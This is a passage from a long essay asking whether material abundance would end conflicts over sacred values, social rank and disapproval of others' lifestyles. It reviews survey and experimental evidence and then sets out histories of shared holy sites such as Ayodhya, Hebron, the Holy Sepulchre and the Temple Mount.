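A second experiment, with 579 people, applied the same offers to nuclear weapons. About as many respondents, 13%, refused to give up the weapons programme at any price, but this time rewards and threats made no clear difference to their approval or anger. People may therefore refuse every price without resenting the offer. This result is uncertain because only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The difference between the energy and weapons experiments was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

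Iranians saw nuclear energy, more than nuclear weapons, as a religious duty and a source of national respect. Their government had long compared the dispute over nuclear energy to earlier foreign interference, including the struggle over Iranian oil. Refusals were also more common among respondents inside Iran than among those abroad. This evidence doesn't prove that official speeches made the energy programme sacred, but the programme did become sacred to some people within a few years. A rich society could acquire new sacred values in the same way, so resolving every conflict over existing ones would not prevent new conflicts.

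### Absolutes that yield to questions

Baron and Leshner (2000) suspected in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that people often declare a value absolute without much thought. In the first of seven small experiments, they read 13 actions to 50 students and asked which were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The actions included buying clothes from a factory that employs young children, cutting down an ancient forest, and taking dying patients' organs without consent. The students gave the absolute answer 57% of the time.

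The interviewer then asked participants to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. They found one for about half of their absolute refusals but withdrew only about 10% of the total.

Another experiment, with 63 people on the internet, made a better comparison by asking some participants to look for exceptions to half of the items on a list but not to the rest. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had reconsidered, but hardly changed on the others (46% to 47%). People seemed to look for exceptions only where asked. But in an experiment with a wider choice of answers, the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57% to 54%, which could easily have been chance.

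Of the 33 exceptions to absolute answers in the experiment with 63 people, 20 involved giving up something to save more of the same thing, such as one species to save several. Only nine involved exchanging it for something different, which could be human lives as well as money. Someone who would sacrifice one forest to save ten would not necessarily sell it to a developer. These answers fit Tetlock's classification better than the idea that everything has a price.

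Baron and Leshner also set absolute values against each other. They asked 52 people to imagine that they were the American president and had to choose which of two government programmes to cut, such as famine relief in Africa and cancer surgery for the poor. Participants who had called both programmes untouchable said about two-thirds of the time that cutting either would not be immoral. In 23% of such cases, they insisted that anyone could always avoid the choice. This looks like wishful thinking, but under extreme material abundance it would be true of programmes that need only goods, so a president would never have to choose between food for one group and surgery for another.

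The clearest evidence that people will compromise on these values comes from varying the risk of harm. In one experiment, 49 people considered a new kind of wheat that could help farmers or feed poor children but might kill a few people who ate it or wipe out a wild species. Some participants said that such wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was never acceptable. These participants still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

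A person who always put avoiding the harm first would never approve the wheat, however small the risk. The participants may have treated a risk of one in ten million as zero, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, people with absolute values also accepted small amounts of harm more readily than large ones, though such values should have led them to reject both. Baron and Leshner concluded that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

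That phrase fits many of their participants but may not fit a settler or a refugee. Most were students, and they had no enemy who would benefit if they gave way. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, contrast such self-recruited students with the Israelis and Palestinians they surveyed at random. Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine exceptions, which is a friendlier request than asking them to accept cash from an opponent. The wording may also have encouraged people to change their answers, since some were told that other people might find great enough benefits if they tried.

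Even so, these results count against taking every absolute refusal at face value. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* reasonably concludes that some protected values are exaggerated moral rules, which people state without imagining the cases in which they would break them. "Never cut down an ancient forest" is easier to remember, and to defend in an argument, than a list of exceptions. A mediator could begin by asking both sides which exceptions, small risks and like-for-like exchanges they would accept, and leave money out of the conversation.

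### Refusal as a bargaining position

Some people say that a thing is beyond price to get a better price for it. Baron and Leshner remarked that negotiators often do this, although they did not test the claim. The earlier example of two communities that claim one shrine shows the incentive. The community without the shrine needs about 20 times the other's wealth to be equally well off. A community can raise that figure by exaggerating how much the shrine matters to it, and if it persuades everyone that no sum would be enough, it may get the shrine.

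The peace deals are a rough test for bluffing. People who were only holding out for more money should be pleased to be offered it, but absolutists on both sides became angrier. This doesn't rule out bluffing, because people who expected politicians to read the survey could exaggerate their anger as well as their attachment. The negotiators who matter most may also feel differently from the public they represent, which is one reason Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders too.

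A negotiation experiment published in 2009 by the management scholar Ann Tenbrunsel and her colleagues is more direct. They found that treating an issue as sacred led to more deadlock when both sides had good alternatives to an agreement, but not when their alternatives were poor. Participants who needed a deal were apparently willing to compromise. That doesn't mean they were insincere, since someone may sincerely hold a principle that they would give up if their family were hungry.

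Wealth may not make people more willing to compromise. A community that already has every producible good can keep refusing offers for its shrine without material loss, whether the shrine is truly beyond price or its leaders only say so.

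## What surveys and population data show as societies grow richer

Experiments last an hour and involve small sums, so they cannot show what happens to people's values over decades of growing wealth. The closest test is the history of countries that have grown rich. If abundance ends conflicts over rank and over how other people live, those conflicts should have started to fade there.

### Less money, but more than other people

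In *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. People cared most about being ahead in looks and in praise from a supervisor, and least about having more holiday than others.

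A simple formula shows how much a person must care about comparison to make that choice. Let satisfaction be

U = ln x − s ln a,

where x is the person's own income and a is what others earn. If everybody's income doubles, satisfaction rises by (1 − s) ln 2. So s is the share of the benefit of a pay rise that disappears when everyone else gets the same rise. It is 0 for someone who ignores other people's incomes and 1 for someone who cares only about the comparison. Choosing the $50,000 world makes sense if s × ln 8 is greater than ln 2, which means that s is above one third.

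Economists have repeated the survey in several countries, mostly with students or other small groups. People tend to care more about their relative position in things others can see, such as houses and cars, than in free time. For *Revisiting Positional Choice* (2024), Behringer, Endres and van Treeck put similar questions to a much larger sample of 1,552 adults in Germany in December 2022. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or say they had no preference.

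In the German survey, 32.8% chose the smaller income that put them ahead of others, and more people chose the larger one. The share who preferred to be ahead was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for having less debt. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people preferred the relative advantage to the absolute one. By the formula, a person needs an s of only 0.26 to choose the lower income in the German question, so a larger share should have chosen it than at Harvard. A smaller share did, which suggests that the Harvard sample was unusually competitive, though the option of having no preference may also have lowered the German figure.

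Behringer and his colleagues checked whether the answers were related to how often people compared themselves with others. People who said they did so often were more likely to choose the world in which they were ahead, for every item except debt. The researchers also found some evidence that people who were satisfied with their household income were more willing to give up money for position, though the result was statistically significant only after they accounted for several other attitudes. Keynes and Hirsch would have expected people who are short of money to take the larger sum, and concern with rank to show more clearly once people have enough.

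The choices are hypothetical. Respondents may also have been thinking of what a high relative income usually buys, such as a house near a good school, even though the question held prices fixed. Studies of real neighbours avoid the first problem.

### Tax records, neighbours and large houses

In 2001, Norway's tax records, which were already public, became easy to search online, so Norwegians could easily look up one another's incomes. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to measure the effect. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

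Putting the records online did not give anyone more to spend, so these changes are good evidence that comparison itself matters. They do not show whether richer people enjoyed knowing their rank or being treated better by neighbours who now knew it too. Either pleasure would persist if goods were free, as long as people still had something to compare.

Norway also found a partial remedy that did not depend on greater wealth. Since 2014, people there have been able to find out who has looked up their records, which the American Economic Association notes may discourage snooping on friends. Making a ranking harder to see can make it less painful, though this would not help with a ranking that people want to display.

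*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) compared Americans' happiness with average earnings in their area. Between 1987 and 1994, interviewers followed 8,944 adults who lived as couples (World Database of Happiness, entry *Luttmer (2005)*). Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, which would put s close to 1. Because the study followed the same people over time, Luttmer could rule out the explanation that unhappy people simply move to richer areas.

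His areas had at least 100,000 inhabitants each, and how close richer people live seems to matter. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American Gallup surveys and found that people did better when incomes were higher in their own postal district, but worse when incomes were higher across the wider metropolitan area. Rich neighbours help pay for local parks and schools, while wealth across a region pushes up the cost of living. Abundance would remove much of both effects, leaving the direct effect of other people's wealth, which might be envy or pleasure at their good fortune.

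Envy is easier to isolate with houses, because a large new house in the next street takes no room away from anyone else's. *The McMansion Effect* (Bellet, 2019) combined three decades of surveys with data on three million suburban American houses. Owners who lived near newly built, very large houses were less satisfied with their own homes, but no less satisfied with their neighbourhood. The effect depended on whether the big houses stood close enough to the road to be seen. These owners were also more likely to extend their homes and take on more debt.

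According to Legally Sociable's *Looking at “The McMansion Effect”* (2019), a blog post on the study, if the houses at the 90th percentile of size became 10% larger, the neighbours' homes would also have to grow by 10% to keep the neighbours as satisfied as before. That again implies an s close to 1, at least when people compare themselves with the top tenth. But in a summary of an earlier version of the study for the London School of Economics (LSE), Bellet reported that being surrounded by smaller houses made no significant difference to how satisfied people were with their own.

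Bellet's homeowners therefore resemble the people in Hopkins's framework who mind having less than others but don't care about having more. Equal abundance could satisfy them, but only until someone built a larger house, and people who build very large houses presumably enjoy standing out.

### Easterlin and his critics

If most people's s is close to 1, growth should do little for average happiness, because everyone's income rises together. In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that the country had not become lastingly happier as it grew richer. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, extend the claim to other countries, arguing that happiness rises with income at any one time, both within and between countries, but does not trend upward as incomes grow.

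Critics have disputed this for decades. Stevenson and her fellow economist Justin Wolfers concluded in 2008 that growth had come with rising happiness. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven assembled 118 survey series, each covering at least 20 years, from 48 countries. Average happiness rose in 67 of the series and fell in 25. It tended to rise more where the economy grew faster, with a correlation of 0.28. Each 1% of growth was associated with a gain of 0.0035 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

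O'Connor (2026) defends the paradox in *The Easterlin Paradox* and considers effects of this size too small to matter. Even on the largest estimate O'Connor and Easterlin obtained, happiness would take about a century to rise by one point if growth were one percentage point higher every year.

Growth seems to have little effect in O'Connor's example mainly because one percentage point is a small change in the growth rate. An extra 1% a year for a century makes a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and a one-point gain in happiness is large for that increase. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, found that countries 2.7 times as rich as others were about 0.75 points happier, before any adjustment for other differences.

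Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's estimate is lower, at about 0.24 points for every doubling of income. Oparina and her colleagues found that doubling one person's income, other things equal, goes with a gain of about 0.3 points. If both figures are right, a country gets most of the benefit from growth that an individual gets from a pay rise, and s is only about 0.1 or 0.2. The comparison is rough, since it combines different surveys and growth can also make people happier through better hospitals or safer streets. But this estimate of s is far below the value near 1 that the studies of neighbours and houses imply.

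The defenders' better argument is that the effect of growth is hard to distinguish from zero in long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series that begins in a slump can make growth look more beneficial than it is. O'Connor therefore treats 13 formerly communist countries separately, because their surveys begin after the collapse and record only the recovery. In *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reran the analysis with one more country in the separate group, and the paradox largely disappeared. The same happened when it used data up to 2020 instead of 2019.

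Oparina and her colleagues used Gallup surveys of more than 1.5 million people between 2009 and 2019. They followed each country from year to year and estimated how much average happiness changed as income grew. The figures below are for a rise in income to 2.7 times its starting level.

| Countries | Estimated gain in happiness, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income (24) | 0.89 | 0.32 |
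| High-income (28) | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| High-income, after adjusting for social conditions and population | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The social conditions include health, corruption, and whether people have someone to rely on. Oparina and her colleagues conclude that growth makes poor countries happier and find no significant effect in rich ones. But the estimate for rich countries is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than two points. O'Connor objects that yearly changes over eleven years cannot reveal a long-run trend, and also does not accept the result for poor countries. Nigeria's income per head, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell.

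People may also change how they use the scale. The usual question asks them to place their life between the worst and the best possible life for them, and the best possible life in 2000 included things that nobody could have in 1959. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, tested for this by comparing what people reported at the time with how they later rated the same period. If Americans rated their lives 6.5 one year and later rated that year 6, they may have become stricter in their ratings. After correcting for this in American surveys from 1959 to 2008, Prati and Senik found that wellbeing had risen substantially, and about as much as national income under some of their assumptions.

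They acknowledge that the surveys would look the same if people had really become harder to please and misremembered how satisfied they used to be. A society whose members score their satisfaction strictly could be very content and still report an average of 7, while people who had become harder to please would have gained little from abundance.

Even a flat trend would not prove that competition for rank had cancelled the benefits of growth. O'Connor argues that comparison with others could in theory explain the whole paradox, but also lists pollution, falling trust and people getting used to what they have as possible causes. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven found some support for the comparison explanation. Growth raised people's ratings of how happy they were more than it raised their ratings of their lives against the best possible life, a question that invites more comparison with others.

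O'Connor also reports that growth is more likely to come with rising happiness where income inequality is stable or falling. This fits poorly with the models in which people care only about their rank, since narrower gaps should then make competition fiercer. It fits better if people mind how far behind they are. Clark, Flèche and Senik (2012) report in *The Great Happiness Moderation* that happiness became more equal within most countries that had grown over the previous forty years, with fewer people rating themselves either very unhappy or very happy. Growing income inequality weakened this trend. Growth therefore seems better at reducing misery than at making people very happy, and abundance would probably reduce misery more if it were shared equally.

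### From survival to self-expression

The best-known theory of how wealth changes people's views of others' lives is more optimistic. From the 1970s on, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were young. People who grew up with hunger or war value security above all, and tend to distrust outsiders and demand conformity. Growing up safe lets people take survival for granted and care more about freedom and self-expression. Adults mostly keep the values of their youth, so a society's values change slowly, as one generation replaces another.

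*Cultural values and digital gap* describes a map on which Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel later placed countries along two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and people at the traditional end tend to reject abortion and divorce. The other runs from survival to self-expression, and accepting homosexuality counts towards self-expression. If Inglehart was right, insecurity partly causes many nosy preferences, and people who had always been materially secure would care much less about how their neighbours live.

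*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested whether countries were becoming more alike, using the World Values Survey, which asked 406,185 people in 76 countries about 40 values between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread between national averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Most of the increase came in the first five of the survey's seven rounds.

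Nearly all these questions are about how other people should live, so the result seems to count against Inglehart's view, though the averages behind it are less unfavorable. In the table, 0 means never justifiable and 1 means always justifiable.

| Question and countries | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap between the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality: Canada and Hong Kong | 0.49 and 0.29 | 0.74 and 0.44 | From 0.20 to 0.30 |
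| Divorce: Australia and Pakistan | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.74 and 0.15 | From 0.35 to 0.59 |

All four became more accepting, and the gaps grew because the Western countries changed faster. But countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%.

Growing wealth does not affect values the same way everywhere. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 a head in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, but their values did not change in the same way. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but found no significant link in Asia or Africa. They suggest that growing wealth may have made values more permissive in Western countries but not in most other places. Even so, rich countries resembled other rich countries,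 and income was the best predictor of which countries shared values, ahead of distance and religion.

Whether diverging values lead to conflict depends on whether people mind what happens abroad. A permissive country and a strict one can live side by side if the people in each don't care about the other's laws, but permissive people often do care. Someone who thinks that gay couples should be free to live as they like will probably object to a foreign government that imprisons them, and will object more the more firmly they hold this view. Many would deny that this is a nosy preference, since they are defending people against interference, but the foreign government would call it meddling.

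Disagreement within a country is harder to avoid, because its citizens have to share laws. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend, with citizens' values growing further apart in some countries and closer together in others. People in rich countries such as Sweden and Norway have come to broadly agree that divorce and abortion are acceptable, which suggests that a country can be rich without lasting conflict over private life.

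### Voters who can afford their values

Even if people disagree no more than before, they may give their disagreements more weight. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that people give moral values more weight when they vote as they grow richer, just as they spend a larger share of their money on luxury goods. Vanderbilt University, where Polborn teaches, gives abortion, gun rights, the environment and gay marriage as examples of these values.

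Suppose one party would leave a voter $2,000 a year better off but disagrees with her about abortion, and voting against her view lowers her utility by 0.05. If she earns $20,000, the money raises her utility by ln(22,000/20,000), or about 0.10, so she votes for that party. If she earns $200,000 and holds the same view on abortion, the money raises her utility by only 0.01, so she votes against the party because of abortion.

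The example works because the benefit is a fixed sum. A tax cut that raised the voter's income by 10% would be worth 0.10 to her at any income, and taxes tend to rise with income. In that case, the rich would give more weight to values only if the benefit of extra income fell faster than the logarithm implies, or if the values themselves mattered more to them. Under extreme material abundance neither condition would be necessary, because no policy could leave the voter short of anything that machines can make.

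In two sets of American data, Enke and his colleagues found, as they expected, that rich people with liberal moral views were considerably more likely to vote against their economic interests than poor people with conservative ones. This contradicts the common view that working-class voters are the ones who put culture before their economic interests. In their 2023 draft, they also use the theory to explain why richer Americans are more likely to vote Republican than poorer ones, although richer states are less likely to do so than poorer states.

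In the Sunday weavers' village, the neighbours' objection came to decide the outcome as the material stakes shrank. The American evidence suggests that something similar already happens at ordinary levels of wealth. This shift may also make politics more bitter. Jung and Clifford examined 21 values in *Varieties of Values* and concluded that the ones people regard as moral are uniquely divisive. People can settle a dispute over a tax rate by agreeing on a figure halfway between two proposals, but there is often no such midpoint in a dispute over whether two men may marry.

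If wealth makes people care more about their values, its effect on nosy preferences depends on what those values are. The rich voters in this study who gave up money for their principles were mostly moral liberals, and on abortion and gay marriage they voted to leave other people alone.

### How much tolerance wealth has brought

Data from the United States support both readings. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. Over roughly the same period, the share willing to vote for a well-qualified atheist as president rose from 18% to 60%, and income per head more than tripled. The change in views on marriage shows that an objection to strangers' private choices can almost vanish, even when nearly everyone once shared it.

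Americans' objections to marriage across party lines grew. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues reported in 2012 that about 5% of Americans in 1960 would have been displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 2010, about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said they would be unhappy. The question's wording had changed, but hardly enough to explain so large a difference. American election surveys also show that opinions on political issues moved further apart between 1988 and 2024, mostly from 2008 to 2020.

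Americans largely stopped minding differences of race but began to mind differences of belief. On balance this still looks like a large gain in liberty, because the old objections had the force of law. In 1958, many states still had laws against interracial marriage, whereas no state has ever banned marriage between Republicans and Democrats. A future society might come to tolerate everything that now divides it and still quarrel over practices nobody has thought of yet.

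### From rich countries to extreme abundance

The richest people in these surveys are still far from abundance. Only one in a thousand people in Oparina and her colleagues' Gallup data had a household income above $372,600 a year, adjusted for household size. The average national income in the same data was about $20,000 a head, and a thousand times that would be $20 million. The richest respondents were mostly more satisfied than a logarithmic curve predicts, so there is no sign that people stop wanting more money within the range Gallup covered. We can't tell from these data whether they would at much higher incomes.

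Today's rich countries also have many shortages that abundance would end, so some of the unhappiness these studies attribute to comparison may instead be worry about being outbid for a house or for care in old age.

Wealth may not be what made people in richer countries more tolerant. Countries that grew rich also built schools and universities, moved people into cities and, in many cases, became democracies, and any of these changes could have increased tolerance. Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected its people's values as much as their incomes did, and Jackson and Medvedev say that the causal link between wealth and values remains unproven. If security makes people tolerant, as Inglehart thought, then abundance should too, as long as people trust it to last. But if the cause is years of education alongside strangers, a village whose machines supplied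 everything might not become any more tolerant.

People's survey answers do have some connection with how they live. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* found that people who highly valued tradition and conformity were less likely to divorce, and that divorce was more common in countries that prize autonomy. But this is evidence about people's own marriages. The World Values Survey asks whether divorce is justifiable, not whether the law should forbid it or whether the respondent would do anything to stop a neighbour. Millions of people disapprove of divorce without trying to stop others from divorcing. A few thousand people determined to ban it can cause far more conflict, but their answers would barely change a national average.

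## How rival claims to holy places have been handled

National averages are also a poor guide to disputes over a single place, because a few dozen determined people can overturn an arrangement that has lasted for generations. When two communities revere the same tomb or hilltop, no machine can make a second one. The history of such places shows what each side has offered the other and what has made settlements last.

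### Are holy places indivisible?

The political scientist Ron Hassner argued in a 2003 article, and later in his book *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), that holy places resist division for three reasons. Believers see the place as a single whole, so dividing it would reduce its value to them. Its boundaries are fixed, so negotiators can't shift them as they might shift the route of a road. And it has no substitute, because its value comes from what believers think happened there. Hassner compares the problem to the judgment of King Solomon, who offered to cut a baby in two so that each of the two women who claimed it could have half.

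He thinks conflict is most likely where believers feel closest to the divine and have strict rules about who may enter and how to behave. A rival's presence can then be an offence in itself. In such cases an exclusive claim comes with a nosy preference about what other people do at the site.

Stacie Goddard, also a political scientist, put more of the blame on leaders. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argued that territory comes to look indivisible because of how politicians justify their claims during negotiations. They choose arguments that will win them an advantage, but those arguments appeal to some groups and alienate others, and can leave each side unable to recognize the other's claim as legitimate. A politician who says that his people need somewhere to pray can later accept half a hill. But if he wins over a religious party by saying that God gave his people the whole hill, he will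 lose that party by accepting half. Goddard's argument is close to Fearon's suspicion that deals usually fail because of domestic politics more than the nature of the prize.

Goddard's book *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* compares Jerusalem with Northern Ireland. Both conflicts had looked insoluble, but after 1998 Northern Ireland moved towards peace while Jerusalem returned to violence. The comparison is good evidence that a conflict can stop looking indivisible, but weaker evidence about shrines. The 1998 agreement allowed people in Northern Ireland to be British, Irish or both, and a government can issue a passport to everyone who wants one, whereas rival claimants to a shrine want the same site.

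*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* also gives more reason for optimism than Hassner does, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion. If Hassner is right, plans to divide a holy place should fail wherever believers agree on exactly where it is. Goddard's account implies that people's ability to share the same place can change over time, depending on what their leaders have said about it.

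### Ayodhya: one side gets the site

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born on a particular spot in Ayodhya, in northern India. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood there from the sixteenth century. After riots in 1856–57, the British colonial government built a wall across the grounds, leaving the mosque to Muslims and the outer courtyard to Hindus. The Supreme Court of India found in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019) that this division had not resolved the conflict, because each side kept trying to exclude the other.

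One night in December 1949, fifty or sixty people broke the locks of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya, India, and placed idols of the Hindu god Ram under its central dome. Officials took charge of the building and allowed a few priests to tend the idols, and Muslims never prayed there again. In December 1992 a crowd tore the mosque down. About 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

The High Court in Allahabad tried another division in 2010. It awarded a third of the land each to the Sunni Waqf Board, which manages Muslim endowments; an order of Hindu ascetics; and the god Ram, who can own property under Indian law. The Supreme Court overturned this in November 2019. According to extracts published by The Wire, the judges thought that dividing the 1,500 square yards would not bring lasting peace. They awarded the whole site for a temple, based on evidence of who had possessed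 it and worshipped there, and said that belief alone could not establish ownership. They also held that Muslims had been unlawfully deprived of their mosque, and ordered the government to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya, about sixteen times the area of the disputed site.

The Waqf Board had itself offered to give up the site three weeks earlier. According to Frontline's *Sunni Waqf board files conditional plea to settle Ayodhya case* (2019), it asked for four guarantees:

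- that other disputed places of worship would stay as they were at independence in 1947
- that Muslims could repair the other mosques in Ayodhya
- that Hindu groups would drop their claims to two mosques in Mathura and Varanasi
- that nothing like the demolition of 1992 would happen again

None of these was a payment. The version reported by Scroll.in included some material help, in that the government would repair the mosques and the Babri Masjid would be rebuilt elsewhere, but it also sought stronger legal protection for other mosques.

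A source at the Board told Frontline that Muslims might never be able to pray at the site even if they won the case. In bargaining theory, the outcome a party gets without a deal is its disagreement point. The Board's was so poor that it was willing to give up its claim to a mosque it had already lost in return for the safety of its remaining mosques. But the trust that wanted to build the temple did not join the proposal, and had reportedly refused similar conditions before. The other Muslim litigants rejected the proposal, according to Bar and Bench.

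After the judgment, the Waqf Board decided not to challenge it and later accepted the five acres of land. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, which had supported the Muslim side in court, wanted to keep contesting it. NDTV reported that the Personal Law Board held that Islamic law forbids exchanging a mosque for money or land. According to Maktoob Media, its members said the land would "neither balance equity nor repair the damage".

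Authorities prepared for violence over the verdict. Scroll.in's *Ayodhya case* reports that several states restricted public gatherings, schools closed, and police in Delhi flew drones. The award has held at Ayodhya, where India's prime minister consecrated the temple in January 2024, but it did not end the wider dispute. That same month, a court in Varanasi allowed Hindus to pray in a cellar of the Gyanvapi mosque, one of the two mosques that the Waqf Board had tried to protect.

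### Hebron: separate rooms and a calendar

Jews and Muslims both revere the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, in the West Bank, as the burial place of Abraham and his family. Muslims call the building above it the Ibrahimi Mosque. For seven centuries Muslim rulers kept Jews out, letting them climb no higher than the seventh step of an outside staircase. After Israel captured Hebron in 1967, it let Jews pray inside at certain times, while Muslims continued to run the building.

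In February 1994 an Israeli settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot dead 29 Muslims as they prayed at the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron. An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended keeping Jewish and Muslim worshippers completely apart. Since then, Jews have used the halls named after Abraham and Jacob, and Muslims the larger hall named after Isaac. Each community has the entire building to itself on ten of its own holy days a year.

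This arrangement combines partition and turn-taking, as bargaining theory recommends, and it has lasted more than thirty years. But Israel imposed it without an agreement between the two communities, and Israeli soldiers guard the entrances. Many Palestinians regard it as punishing the victims, since Muslims lost part of their mosque after a massacre of Muslims. Nobody knows how long the division would last if the soldiers left.

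Dividing the rooms also leaves some things shared, such as sound. Muslims regard the call to prayer as a duty, and Jewish worshippers in the next room will hear it however the rooms are allocated. The Palestinian ministry of religious affairs said that Israel had blocked the call 150 times in November 2026, according to Shorouk News' *الأوقاف الفلسطينية* (2026). At five calls a day, that would be every call in the month. The ministry speaks for one side, and its count needs independent confirmation.

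### The Holy Sepulchre: a freeze on every right

Six Christian communities share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, where many Christians believe Jesus was crucified and buried. The Greek Orthodox, Roman Catholic and Armenian churches control most of it, and the Copts, Ethiopians and Syriac Orthodox have smaller rights. For centuries the larger churches competed for control by lobbying and paying officials of the Ottoman Empire, which ruled the city. An Ottoman decree of 1852 ended this by freezing everyone's rights as they stood. The European powers endorsed this arrangement, known as the Status Quo, in the Treaty of Berlin in 1878.

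At the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, the rules cover who may clean a step, hang a lamp or repair a wall, because any of these acts can count as evidence of ownership. The churches take turns holding services at the tomb at night. A wooden ladder has stood on a ledge above the entrance since at least the eighteenth century because no one can move it without seeming to claim the ledge. Two Muslim families look after the main door; one keeps the key and the other opens the door.

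Monks still fight at the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. In 2002 a Coptic monk on the roof moved his chair into the shade. Ethiopian monks took this as a claim to the spot, and eleven people went to hospital after the fight that followed. Israeli police had to separate Greek and Armenian monks in 2008. But no church has driven out another since 1852, and the 1852 arrangement has survived Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli rule.

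Hassner's theory doesn't fully explain this case. The church is as sacred as any place in Christianity, and its boundaries are exact, yet its users have divided it down to individual steps. It helps that they are all Christian. A Greek monk may want the Armenians to have less of the building, but he doesn't think an Armenian Mass makes it unholy. Each denomination therefore seems to value its own worship more than it minds the others', which turn-taking requires. It also helps that the enforcers, the four governments and the doorkeepers, have not wanted the tomb for their own worship.

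### The Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif

A short walk away is a walled compound of about 35 acres. Jews call it the Temple Mount because their two ancient temples stood there, and it is the holiest place in Judaism. Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif. It contains the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock, and is the third-holiest place in Islam, after Mecca and Medina.

When Israel captured the compound in June 1967, its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left the daily running to the Waqf, an Islamic trust backed by Jordan. Israeli police controlled security. Jews could visit but not pray there, and worshipped instead at the Western Wall below. Israel's chief rabbis made this arrangement much easier by ruling that Jews should not enter the compound, in case they stepped on the site of the Temple's inner sanctuary while ritually impure. For Jews who accepted the ruling, staying out honoured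 the place, so their reverence did not conflict with Muslim control. Hassner takes this as evidence that religious leaders can make a holy place easier to share by changing what believers think it requires of them.

Negotiators tried to replace the arrangement in 2000. Talks at Camp David failed, and the second Palestinian uprising began after the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon visited the compound. In December, President Clinton suggested Palestinian sovereignty over the compound and Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall, with any digging beneath requiring both sides' consent. Both sides had reservations, and they reached no agreement. Burgess (2004), in *The Sacred Site in Civil Space*, argued that peacemakers had failed partly because they ignored the tension between the sacred and the civil in the region's politics.

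The rabbis' ruling has since lost much of its influence. By activists' counts, Jewish visits rose from fewer than 6,000 in 2009 to more than 50,000 in 2022. Some visitors began to pray, quietly at first and later openly. Israel's police minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, led prayers there in August 2025, while the prime minister's office said the policy had not changed.

In 2026 the rule against Jewish prayer was therefore still the declared policy, and still disputed, but practice no longer followed it. At an emergency meeting in Amman, ministers from Arab and Muslim countries warned that Israel risked dismantling the status quo and setting off a wider religious confrontation, according to Arab News' *Continued violations of Al-Aqsa status quo could lead to ‘catastrophic situation’* (2026). In November WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, reported Jewish rituals under police protection in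 *Dozens of colonists storm Al-Aqsa Mosque, perform Talmudic rituals* (2026). The agency calls the visitors "colonists", though many of them would call themselves pilgrims. Eight days later it reported another visit, by 115 Israelis.

Many Muslims object to Jewish prayer at the compound because they see it as a step towards partition, and they cite Hebron as the precedent. The dispute is not about space. About 70,000 Muslims attended Friday prayers there on 13 November, by the Waqf's count in NEWSru.co.il's *Вакф* (2026), so the compound has room for 115 people on a Wednesday.

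These changes support Goddard's view that the same place can be easier or harder to share at different times. They give less reason for optimism about what leaders can achieve, since the rabbis of 1967 made the place easier to share, but later rabbis and politicians undid part of their work within two generations.

### What money and goods achieved

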